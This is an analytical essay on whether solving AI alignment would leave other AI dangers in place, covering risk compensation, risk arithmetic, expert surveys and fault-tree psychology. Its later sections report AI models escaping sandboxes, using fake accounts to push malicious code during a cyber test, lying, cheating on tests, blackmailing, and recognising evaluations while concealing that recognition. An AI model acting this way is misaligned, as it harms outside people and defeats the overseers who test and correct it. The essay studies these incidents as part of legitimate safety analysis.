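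Companies have voluntarily slowed down a little. In September, Constantin reports, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because one of its agents had broken out of a restricted training environment. OpenAI says it did this "at a real competitive cost". In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, according to Faisal. These delays are evidence that some developers will sometimes give up time for safety. But they are short, and a company could end them as soon as it felt reassured.

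### How developers could use up the safety

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer. Suppose each deployment of a new AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and developers make 100 deployments. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5 per cent. A better alignment method that halves the chance per deployment would reduce this total to 4.9 per cent if developers still made 100 deployments. But if the method makes them confident enough to make 200, the total goes back to 9.5 per cent. With 150 deployments it would be 7.2 per cent, and with 300 it would be 13.9 per cent.

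Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of how competition produces this effect. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a puzzle. In it, researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every company and government about it. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

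In the model, each company trades off safety against performance. Accepting more risk lets it build a more capable system, which earns more if there is no disaster. A safety breakthrough lets a company reduce risk at the same performance, improve performance at the same risk, or do something in between. Its rivals have the same options, so a company that takes only the extra safety may lose customers to one that takes the extra performance.

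Whether a safety breakthrough lowers the total risk depends on how much more performance companies can get. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that reckless companies may already be at a "performance boundary", where further improvement is too expensive. They can't trade the added safety for more performance, so the breakthrough reduces the risk. Companies that have been holding back out of caution can respond by going faster. Small safety improvements might then not reduce the risk at all, and it is certain to fall only when alignment becomes so cheap that these companies reach the boundary. A modest safety breakthrough may therefore help most when companies are reckless.

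A breakthrough can also raise the total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research helps companies exceed the current limit on performance, which could let even reckless companies undo some of the safety gain.

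Competition isn't essential to the effect. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single developer that does no safety work and benefits from everybody else's. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gains C from the AI's capabilities on top of k, the value it places on life without AI. A catastrophe is worth nothing. If S is the amount of safety work, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and the developer chooses C to maximise

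e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k if S is greater than k. The table uses k = 1 and a maximum C of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the developer chooses (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

With little safety work, advanced AI is so dangerous that the developer does not build it. More safety work makes the risk worth taking for the developer, so it builds the AI, and the chance of survival falls by more than half. This choice is rational by the developer's own valuation, since its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.89. Everyone else faces the same risk but may care much less about what the AI can do. Once capability reaches its ceiling, further safety work only raises the chance of survival.

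Aviation has followed a similar course. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anybody would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led to more flying and more accidents. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines did little to offset this by taking more risks, since they gain little by flying recklessly.

The essay does not claim that its model describes AI. According to the essay, risk compensation is likely to be partial in most fields, partly because people take time to respond and are safer in the meantime.

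### The evidence from cars

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that these rules had not reduced deaths. He argued that more deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, had cancelled out the benefit to those inside. The summary of Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) is more cautious, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

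Other researchers soon challenged the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several studies had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' direct benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no offset.

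So the car rules probably saved many lives, and Peltzman's finding of a complete offset looks like an exception, but the behaviour he described still seems to be real. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) mention research in which parents paid less attention to babies in bath seats designed to prevent drowning, and took fewer precautions with cigarette lighters that had a safety device. *Notes on risk compensation* adds that drivers may need years to notice that cars have become safer, so studies done soon after a rule changes could miss some of the effect.

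AI companies are in some ways more like racing drivers than commuters. The same essay reports especially strong evidence of risk compensation in NASCAR, an American motor-racing series, where driving slightly faster can win a race. Speeding saves a commuter a few minutes and may lead to a fine, whereas an AI company that moves slightly faster may win a huge market, and no law yet limits how fast it can go. Most of the people it endangers are also outside the company, just as Peltzman's pedestrians were outside the car.

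A reader of the essay objected that a new safety method can make companies less cautious only if they are holding back to begin with. If they are already going as fast as they can, the method just reduces the risk. The author agreed that there was little restraint in AI at the time, but thought this could change. The pauses of autumn 2026 suggest that it has begun to. A method that would have prevented the escape at OpenAI might also have prevented the pause.

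The reader added that safety research often helps developers agree about how large the risks are. This matters because the company that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Research that corrected its estimate could make it more careful, even if other research made everyone else bolder.

If researchers have eliminated misalignment completely, risk compensation cannot bring it back, because more deployments add no risk of misalignment when each one has none. Risk compensation does matter for partial solutions, which are the only kind developers are likely to recognise with confidence, and for the other dangers of AI. For example, a company that fully trusted its AI to obey might sell a much more powerful version to many more people, including some who wanted to build weapons.

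A firm limit on capability, like the ceiling in the table, would prevent developers from using up their safety in this way. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would loosen as safety methods improved, so they allow some risk compensation by design. If regulators let companies double their deployments every time a new method halved the chance of disaster from each deployment, the total risk in the earlier example would stay at 9.5 per cent however good the methods became.

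## How much of the risk is misalignment

Solving alignment would remove most of the danger if misaligned AI is the main threat, but much less if people are more likely to cause a catastrophe with AI that obeys them. The remaining risk is the chance of catastrophe if misalignment were no longer a problem. Nobody can measure it from past cases, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened, but simple arithmetic shows what it depends on.

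### Calculating the remaining risk

Two dangers are independent if learning that one has struck tells you nothing about whether the other will. If all the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of the individual dangers. Each bracket is the chance of escaping one danger, so multiplying them gives the chance of escaping them all.

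Suppose, using invented figures, that misalignment has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a seizure of power 10 per cent, misuse 8 per cent and the gradual loss of human influence 5 per cent. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.92 × 0.95, or 62.9 per cent, so the total risk is 37.1 per cent.

| Situation | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All four dangers remain | 37.1% |
| Misalignment is gone and the others are unchanged | 21.3% |
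| Misalignment is gone and aligned AI halves the others | 11.1% |
| Misalignment is gone but obedient AI doubles the danger of a seizure of power | 30.1% |

Removing a 20 per cent danger lowers the total risk by only 15.7 points, because in some of the futures where misaligned AI would have caused a catastrophe, another danger would have caused one anyway. Those futures account for the other 4.3 points (21.3 per cent of 20).

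Solving alignment could also raise or lower the other risks. Aligned AI might help doctors stop an epidemic or help investigators uncover a plot. But armies might trust obedient AI enough to replace their soldiers with it, which would make a coup easier. In this example, the risk of a seizure of power would have to rise from 10 to 28 per cent to cancel the benefit of solving alignment. That would be a very large increase, so solving alignment still looks worthwhile here, but the benefit could range from 7 to 26 percentage points depending on how people use the aligned AI.

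Real dangers are probably not independent, since a reckless race between developers would make several of them more likely at once. Suppose the world is equally likely to be reckless or careful. In the reckless world, each danger is 1.8 times as likely as in the first example, and in the careful world it is a fifth as likely. The average chance of each danger is unchanged, but the total risk falls from 37.1 to 33.7 per cent because the disasters occur together more often. Removing misalignment now lowers the total by 13.4 points, to 20.3 per cent, compared with 15.7 points in the first example.

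If instead no two dangers occurred in the same future, the total risk would be 43 per cent, and removing misalignment would lower it by the full 20 points. So people who agree about the size of every danger can still disagree about how much solving alignment would reduce the total.

Dependence also makes the phrase "if alignment were solved" ambiguous. In the example with reckless and careful worlds, someone who learned that misalignment would not cause a catastrophe would have some evidence that they lived in the careful world. They should then put the remaining risk at 17.2 per cent. But if engineers removed misalignment from both worlds and changed nothing else, the remaining risk would be 20.3 per cent. A forecaster asked about a future with aligned AI could reasonably give either answer.

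### What experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. 214 of the experts completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

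For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. This threshold is low compared with humanity permanently losing control of its future, since a software failure that killed nobody but cost more than $100 billion would meet it.

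The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
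| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

On these figures, deliberate attacks are a somewhat greater danger than misalignment in both scenarios. The ranking is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. But the experts evidently did not think misalignment was the only serious danger before 2030.

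The categories overlap, so adding up the figures would not give misalignment's share. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, and those systems might cause harm because they are misaligned. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", received 21.5 per cent under business as usual and covers harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon could be counted there or under weapons.

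The formula for independent risks does not solve this problem. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm and the other six more than 5 per cent. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 89 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts to estimate that overall chance, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. The figures also come from different groups of experts, with between 34 and 163 rating each risk.

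Neither scenario describes a world with aligned AI. The estimate for misalignment roughly halved under the pragmatic measures, but the estimates for every other risk also fell. Saeri and colleagues described these measures only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards in the models cannot resolve problems like this, which arise from market structure and the distribution of wealth.

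The short horizon probably makes misalignment look less important. Someone who expected a misaligned superintelligence to take over in 2035 could agree with every figure in the table and still think misalignment was by far the greatest danger. The experts also answered in late 2025, before much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

The absolute figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do, and specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters. Forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for 2030. Much of that difference presumably comes from the definitions, since a disaster that kills a million people is much more likely than one that kills 800 million.

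### Two surveys from 2020 and 2021

Two older surveys asked more directly about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of the future's potential. Both predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how the field used to think than of the danger from current systems.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. Of these, 75 replied. The median respondent gave a total of 50 per cent to three scenarios in which powerful, misaligned AI takes control. The other half went to two further scenarios and a category for everything else.

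This is only weak evidence that solving alignment would remove about half the risk. The researchers disagreed widely, and every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one of them. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The definition of a catastrophe due to AI was also very broad. In reply to a reader, Clarke and colleagues said they had meant it to include cases such as a nuclear war that aligned AI would have prevented, but should have made this clear.

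Even if misalignment accounted for exactly half of the risk, solving it could leave more than half of the original risk, because the respondents divided up the catastrophes that happen while misalignment is still a danger. For example, if people prevented a misaligned AI from taking over in 2040, they would still be exposed to a virus that terrorists might release in 2045.

For *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was 20 per cent for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. It was 30 per cent for the chance that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

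Respondents were asked to judge whether humanity had done too little safety research by imagining a world that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for 200 years before advanced AI arrived. Some thought that even this would leave much of the danger. One put the risk from too little research at 26 per cent and the risk from AI not doing what people intended at 66 per cent. This respondent explained that developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, that competition might lead to disaster if alignment always made AI less capable, or that alignment might be impossible. Another, who gave 20 and 90 per cent for the same two risks, thought that enough technical research was "necessary but not sufficient".

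These answers concern the gap between finding a method and everyone using it. They give little information about the danger from people whose AI obeys them, because neither question covered it directly. A few respondents included such problems in their answers anyway. One rated the risk from too little research slightly higher than the risk from misalignment, reasoning that technical research could also help with other existential risks from AI.

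The two surveys also differ on the overall level of risk. Clarke and colleagues' respondents gave a median of 10 per cent for existential catastrophe from any AI-related cause, including misuse, which is a third of the median Bensinger found for misalignment alone.

The samples may explain part of the difference. MIRI's staff tend to be pessimistic, and they made up 5 of the 27 people who stated an affiliation in Bensinger's survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. The wording may also have mattered. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of possible answers, fourteen below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. If such details can change the median this much, a difference of a few percentage points between two dangers doesn't mean much.

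### Estimates that assume alignment is solved

It would be more useful to ask people directly how likely a catastrophe would be if alignment were solved, but few published estimates from 2025 or 2026 are based on that question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, notes that researchers lack data even on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

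Some people have given separate estimates for misalignment and for other dangers from AI. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* reviews a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. The reviewer puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 per cent, and the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 per cent. If the two are independent, the total is about 10.4 per cent, and solving alignment would lower it by only 2.4 points.

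The reviewer gets 2.6 per cent by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. The reviewer gives a 90 per cent chance that people build superintelligence, a 30 per cent chance that today's training methods would leave it catastrophically misaligned, and a 30 per cent chance that researchers then fail to solve the problem. The reviewer also gives roughly even odds that an earlier, smaller disaster would frighten governments into stopping development, and an 80 per cent chance that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.

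A reader objected that mistakes in these estimates are probably correlated. For example, if today's methods fail, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so researchers are also less likely to solve it by working harder. The reviewer had tried to allow for this by estimating each chance on the assumption that the other safeguards had failed, but it is hard to tell whether he or she allowed for it enough. If the chance that researchers fail were 60 per cent instead of 30, the risk from misalignment would double to 5.2 per cent, still less than the 8 per cent from other causes.

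Critch's 2024 forecast implied a far higher remaining risk, about 77 per cent, mostly because Critch expected automated industries to crowd out the ones that keep people alive. The reviewer and Critch both attribute more of the danger to other causes than to misalignment, but they differ almost tenfold on how much would remain. Someone who accepted the reviewer's figures could see solving alignment as a modest improvement to a fairly safe future, while Critch's figures imply that humanity would probably die out even if alignment were solved.

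The 10 per cent estimate in the forum essay about steam engines is also conditional, but only on alignment being easy. Developers might still not use the alignment methods, so the estimate is not comparable with figures that are conditional on every AI being aligned.

Better estimates should be possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees generating informative forecasting* describes interviews with 21 experts and three highly skilled general forecasters. The researchers asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that could serve as early indicators. They could use the same approach to ask how the forecast would change if every leading developer adopted an alignment method that kept working.

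The question would have to specify whether the AI served its operators or acted on good values, since a forecaster worried about coups might answer very differently in each case. It would also have to specify whether forecasters should treat success at alignment as a sign that developers were careful in general. Otherwise, the answers would be hard to compare.

### Whether one unsolved problem is enough for disaster

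The essay that listed eight problems besides alignment argued that solving one of them does only a little good if any of the others could ruin the future. Whether this is true depends on how likely the others are to do so. If the dangers are independent, eliminating one lowers the total risk by

its own probability × the chance of escaping all the others

In the invented example, people have a 78.7 per cent chance of escaping the three dangers other than misalignment, so eliminating misalignment lowers the total risk by nearly four-fifths as much as it would if misalignment were the only danger. If each of the other three had a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of escaping them all would be 0.1 per cent. The essay would then be right, because eliminating misalignment would lower the total risk by only 0.02 percentage points.

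The essay is also right about dangers that can arise in another way if one way is blocked. If inspectors make it impossible to give an army's AI a secret loyalty, a general planning a coup may look for loyal officers or another supplier. Preventing one kind of coup therefore lowers the risk by less than the formula suggests, unless the alternatives are much harder.

People need not wait until they can solve every problem at once. Each solution makes the next one more valuable, because preventing one catastrophe does less good if another is likely to happen anyway. In the invented example, eliminating the risk of a seizure of power lowers the total risk by 7.0 points if misalignment is still a problem and by 8.7 points if it is not. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment therefore has a stronger reason to work on preventing a seizure of power.

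*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, traces how separate dangers could each lead to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. It does not estimate the probability of catastrophe. A catastrophe could begin with misaligned AI, harmful human use, failures inside organisations or competition to deploy AI quickly. Typically, the harm must then spread, people must fail to stop it, and the survivors must be unable to recover.

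Alignment would prevent some catastrophes from beginning. Blocking an essential step in a pathway to catastrophe lowers the risk from that pathway. But according to the analysis, people can't say how far the overall risk has fallen until they also examine the other pathways and any weaknesses the pathways share.

Other measures act later and could help against several dangers at once. Emergency food stores, for instance, would help people survive the collapse of farming and transport whether a misaligned AI or a terrorist had caused it. If such measures halved the risk from each of the four dangers in the invented example, the total risk would fall from 37.1 to 20.0 per cent. Eliminating misalignment would lower it slightly less, to 21.3 per cent.

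But food stores would do little for people who lost their influence gradually, because there might be no sudden disaster to recover from. Their recovery would depend on whether they still had a realistic way to take back decisions they had handed to AI. If the later measures halved only the other three dangers, the total risk would be 22.0 per cent, about the same as if misalignment had been eliminated. Halving three very different dangers could be harder than solving alignment, and we can't tell from these figures which would be the better use of the same money or time.

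## Whether progress on alignment makes people complacent

People could mistake success on alignment for evidence that unrelated problems are solved. For example, if an AI company's newest model passed every alignment test, a government might cancel its work on preventing AI-assisted coups. The results would be a reason to worry less about the model turning on its operators, but they would give almost no information about what the operators might do.

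Solving one problem is evidence that another is solved only if the success would have been less likely with the other problem unsolved. Suppose the chance of a coup is 10 per cent. If models pass their alignment tests equally often whether or not a coup is coming, a pass should leave the estimate at 10 per cent. But careless developers might make both failed tests and coups more likely. If models pass 90 per cent of the time when no coup is coming and 80 per cent of the time when one is, a pass should lower the estimate to 9 per cent. Someone who lowered it to 3 per cent would be too reassured by the pass.

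People can also decide too early that alignment is solved. Better alignment tests could correct that belief, but they would not help a government that is right about alignment but underestimates the risk of a coup. Moving staff from alignment to preventing coups can be sensible if coups have become the larger danger. A researcher who leaves alignment work and feels less worried could be making either mistake or responding sensibly, so it matters what they conclude about the other dangers and why.

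### The change of mood

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. His new estimate assumed no further progress on alignment.

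One reason for this optimism is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. The most impressive systems at the time learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself, and nobody knew how to teach such a system about kindness. A language model already captures fairly well what people mean by "helpful" or "harmless", so developers can refer to these ideas when they train it.

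In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argues that models have become better at following their developers' intentions as training has intensified. He discusses an experiment in which an AI stock trader, pressed by colleagues to make money, used an illegal tip they gave it. He thinks the AI reasonably guessed that its managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. Clear instructions to make such trades raised its rate of misbehaviour to nearly 100 per cent, and clear instructions against them lowered it to nearly zero.

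He also cites Cundy and Gleave, who cut a model's rate of lying from 25 to 5 per cent by training it against a lie detector that read its internal activity. He had expected models trained by reward to cheat far more than they did. Their written reasoning was mostly honest, and nobody had seen them plotting to take over the world. His plan for more capable systems is to use each aligned model to help supervise the next.

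That plan requires time to correct mistakes. Garriga-Alonso expects developers to have that time, because progress has been smooth and a new model costs so much to build that none will suddenly overpower everyone else. If he is right, developers can fail at alignment several times and learn from the failures.

Leike had been less optimistic early in 2025, when he wrote a memo inside Anthropic about how nervous the latest models made him. Several had lied frequently, cheated on programming tests or been willing to blackmail people. By the time he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, he thought the memo had turned out to be too gloomy. But he still called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, and warned that "knowing how to do it is not enough to win".

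Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, also thinks well of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that if he had to choose between acting on the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical human, he would probably pick Claude's. Like Leike, he worries that researchers have had little practice with the difficult part, overseeing systems much smarter than they are.

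At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger estimated how likely three routes to misalignment were to become catastrophic problems. He reviewed them about two years later.

| How a model might become misaligned | Chance of a catastrophic problem, in early 2024 | Hubinger's later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Further training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but so far people can easily detect it |
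| Training on long projects in the real world rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Developers have done little of this training |

The clearest good news was about the route that had worried him least. Good behaviour from today's chatbots is only weak evidence about how an AI trained to run a business for years would behave. Such an AI might learn that money and influence help with almost any goal. If it had acquired aims its developers did not want, it might behave well during training so that they would leave those aims alone.

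Others quoted by Transformer doubt that developers will do what is needed even if alignment is possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies won't make AI safe enough without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has estimated that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He thinks the risk depends greatly on how hard people try, which makes complacency especially dangerous.

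### What tests found later in 2026

An incident in July 2026 was harder for the optimists to explain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had left the internet connection on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

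*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave bad arguments for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This is hard to reconcile with Garriga-Alonso's account of the stock trader, in which a model misbehaves mainly because it has misunderstood what people want. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

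Anthropic became less confident in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests.

The results for Mythos 5.2 in November were much better. One test placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program. The model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). As in September, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

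But the model may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's evaluations, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. In its own audits, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for the narrower set of cases where awareness of being tested shaped a choice. This appeared to happen in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

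These figures do not show that the model would behave worse if it were sure nobody was testing it. A careful person might suspect a test and do the right thing anyway. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, including whether it makes it better or worse.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of test runs. If it misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when suspicious and 40 per cent of the time otherwise, it misbehaves in under 3 per cent of test runs overall. In ordinary use, where it might seldom be suspicious, the rate could be close to 40 per cent. Researchers could discover this by separately examining the runs in which the model wasn't suspicious. In a thousand test runs, there would be about 40 of these, and the model would misbehave in about 16 of them.

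Leike gives some evidence that the effect is smaller than this. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to notice tests. Removing the data made the model less suspicious and better behaved, the opposite of what one would expect if suspicion had been holding back bad behaviour. But this was one older model, and according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models after Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

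It is also getting harder to see when a model suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, while the previous model identified 72 per cent and disclosed this in 11 per cent. Developers who judge a model by what it writes could easily miss the change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

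It is too early to say from this evidence that alignment is solved, although researchers have clearly become better at correcting the faults they can find. Someone who fully trusted the November results would be overconfident about alignment, but might still be right about coups and engineered viruses.

### Whether the optimists stopped worrying about other dangers

Garriga-Alonso's essay prompted a forum participant to argue that an obedient superintelligence would solve most of the remaining problems, but Garriga-Alonso himself wanted people to put the effort that alignment no longer needed into "the world's actual biggest problems". His list included factory farming, bioterrorism, the welfare of AI systems, the danger that somebody becomes a permanent dictator, and economic pressures that might destroy what people value.

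He left disease and poverty off the list because he expected the growth that AI brings to solve them. But he thought this depended on how people share power afterwards, and that the sick and poor would be in terrible trouble if that went badly. So he did not think aligned AI would be enough even to end poverty.

Garriga-Alonso was more relaxed about misuse, for reasons that had little to do with alignment. He thought companies could make their data centres much more secure with existing programming tools. He also thought language models did not yet help bioterrorists much, and might still not when AI reached human level, because they were so much better at programming than at anything else. This second view has held up poorly, since Anthropic judged in its September system card that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical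 weapon. He seems to have underestimated how quickly the models would learn biology, but he did not base his view on the models being well behaved. He wanted more investment in defences against biological attack in any case.

Dalrymple's estimate is harder to judge. It covers only human extinction caused by AI, so it excludes a permanent dictatorship. Lowering it because models are better aligned makes sense if he had thought nearly all of the extinction risk came from misaligned AI. If the dangers are independent and the others did not change, the fall from about 45 to about 6.5 per cent implies that he had put the chance of extinction from misalignment alone at 41 per cent or more. Readers could still mistake a lower chance of extinction for a lower chance of every AI catastrophe.

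Mowshowitz's review of Mythos 5.2 treats misalignment and the speeding up of AI research as separate questions. He accepted that the risk of misalignment was low but still objected strongly to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for speeding up AI research.

The release of Mythos 5.2 illustrates why misalignment and misuse need separate answers. The model stayed inside its sandbox far more reliably than Mythos 5, but it was also better at finding weaknesses in software. Given 1,829 known flaws to rediscover, it found 89.6 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Companies can use this ability to repair their programs, but criminals can also use it to break into them, so Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards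 in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic would have had no reason to do this if good alignment had made misuse impossible.

So the best-known optimists are poor examples of the error. But they are specialists who have thought about many AI risks for years. A minister who hears on the news that scientists have solved AI safety may not have other dangers in mind.

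### How people judge an incomplete list

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice that a list of dangers is incomplete. They used a fault tree, a diagram in which each branch is a type of cause, to show why a car might fail to start. The full version had seven branches, including a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". They asked people to estimate what share of failures belonged under each branch.

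College students who saw the full tree put 39 per cent of failures under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, and 7.8 per cent under "all other problems". Other students saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 46.8 per cent under "all other problems". They put 14 per cent there and spread most of the difference over the remaining branches. When a different set of branches was left out, students put 23 per cent under "all other problems" when they should have put about 61 per cent.

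Experienced garage mechanics did better, but their estimate for "all other problems" still rose by only about half as much as it should have. They knew that cars have ignition systems, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the mistake.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. People might not think of causes that nobody has mentioned. They might file a missing cause under a branch that is still there, such as counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. Or they might trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Similarly, someone reading a report on AI risk might not think of a coup, might count it as a form of misalignment, or might assume that experts would have mentioned it if it mattered.

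A company's safety report that covered only misalignment could therefore leave readers too confident, even if every sentence in it was true. Adding "other risks may remain" would probably not help much, since the students underused the branch for other problems. Naming the other dangers should work better.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree divided it into two branches. This is a reason for caution about the 2020 survey. Its median respondent attributed half the chance of an AI catastrophe to misaligned AI taking control, but three of the six categories described that danger, so someone with no opinion who divided the total equally would have given the same answer. The respondents' views varied too much for this to fully explain the result, but a survey with one category for misalignment and three for misuse might have produced a different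 one.

The fault-tree experiment did not test what happens when people see a branch and then learn that somebody has fixed that problem. Someone who crosses misalignment off a list that also includes coups can still see coups on the list, and may even pay them more attention. The results therefore apply best to people who have only ever heard about misalignment.

### Doing one thing and stopping

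Research on "single-action bias" is more relevant to how good news affects people. The psychologist Elke Weber gave this name to people's tendency to take one step against a threat and then stop, even when further steps would help. In a study of Illinois farmers in the 1990s, she found that those who worried about climate change tended to do only one of three things: change how they farmed, protect themselves financially or support government action. Later work in Argentina found that farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate their land or insure their crops.

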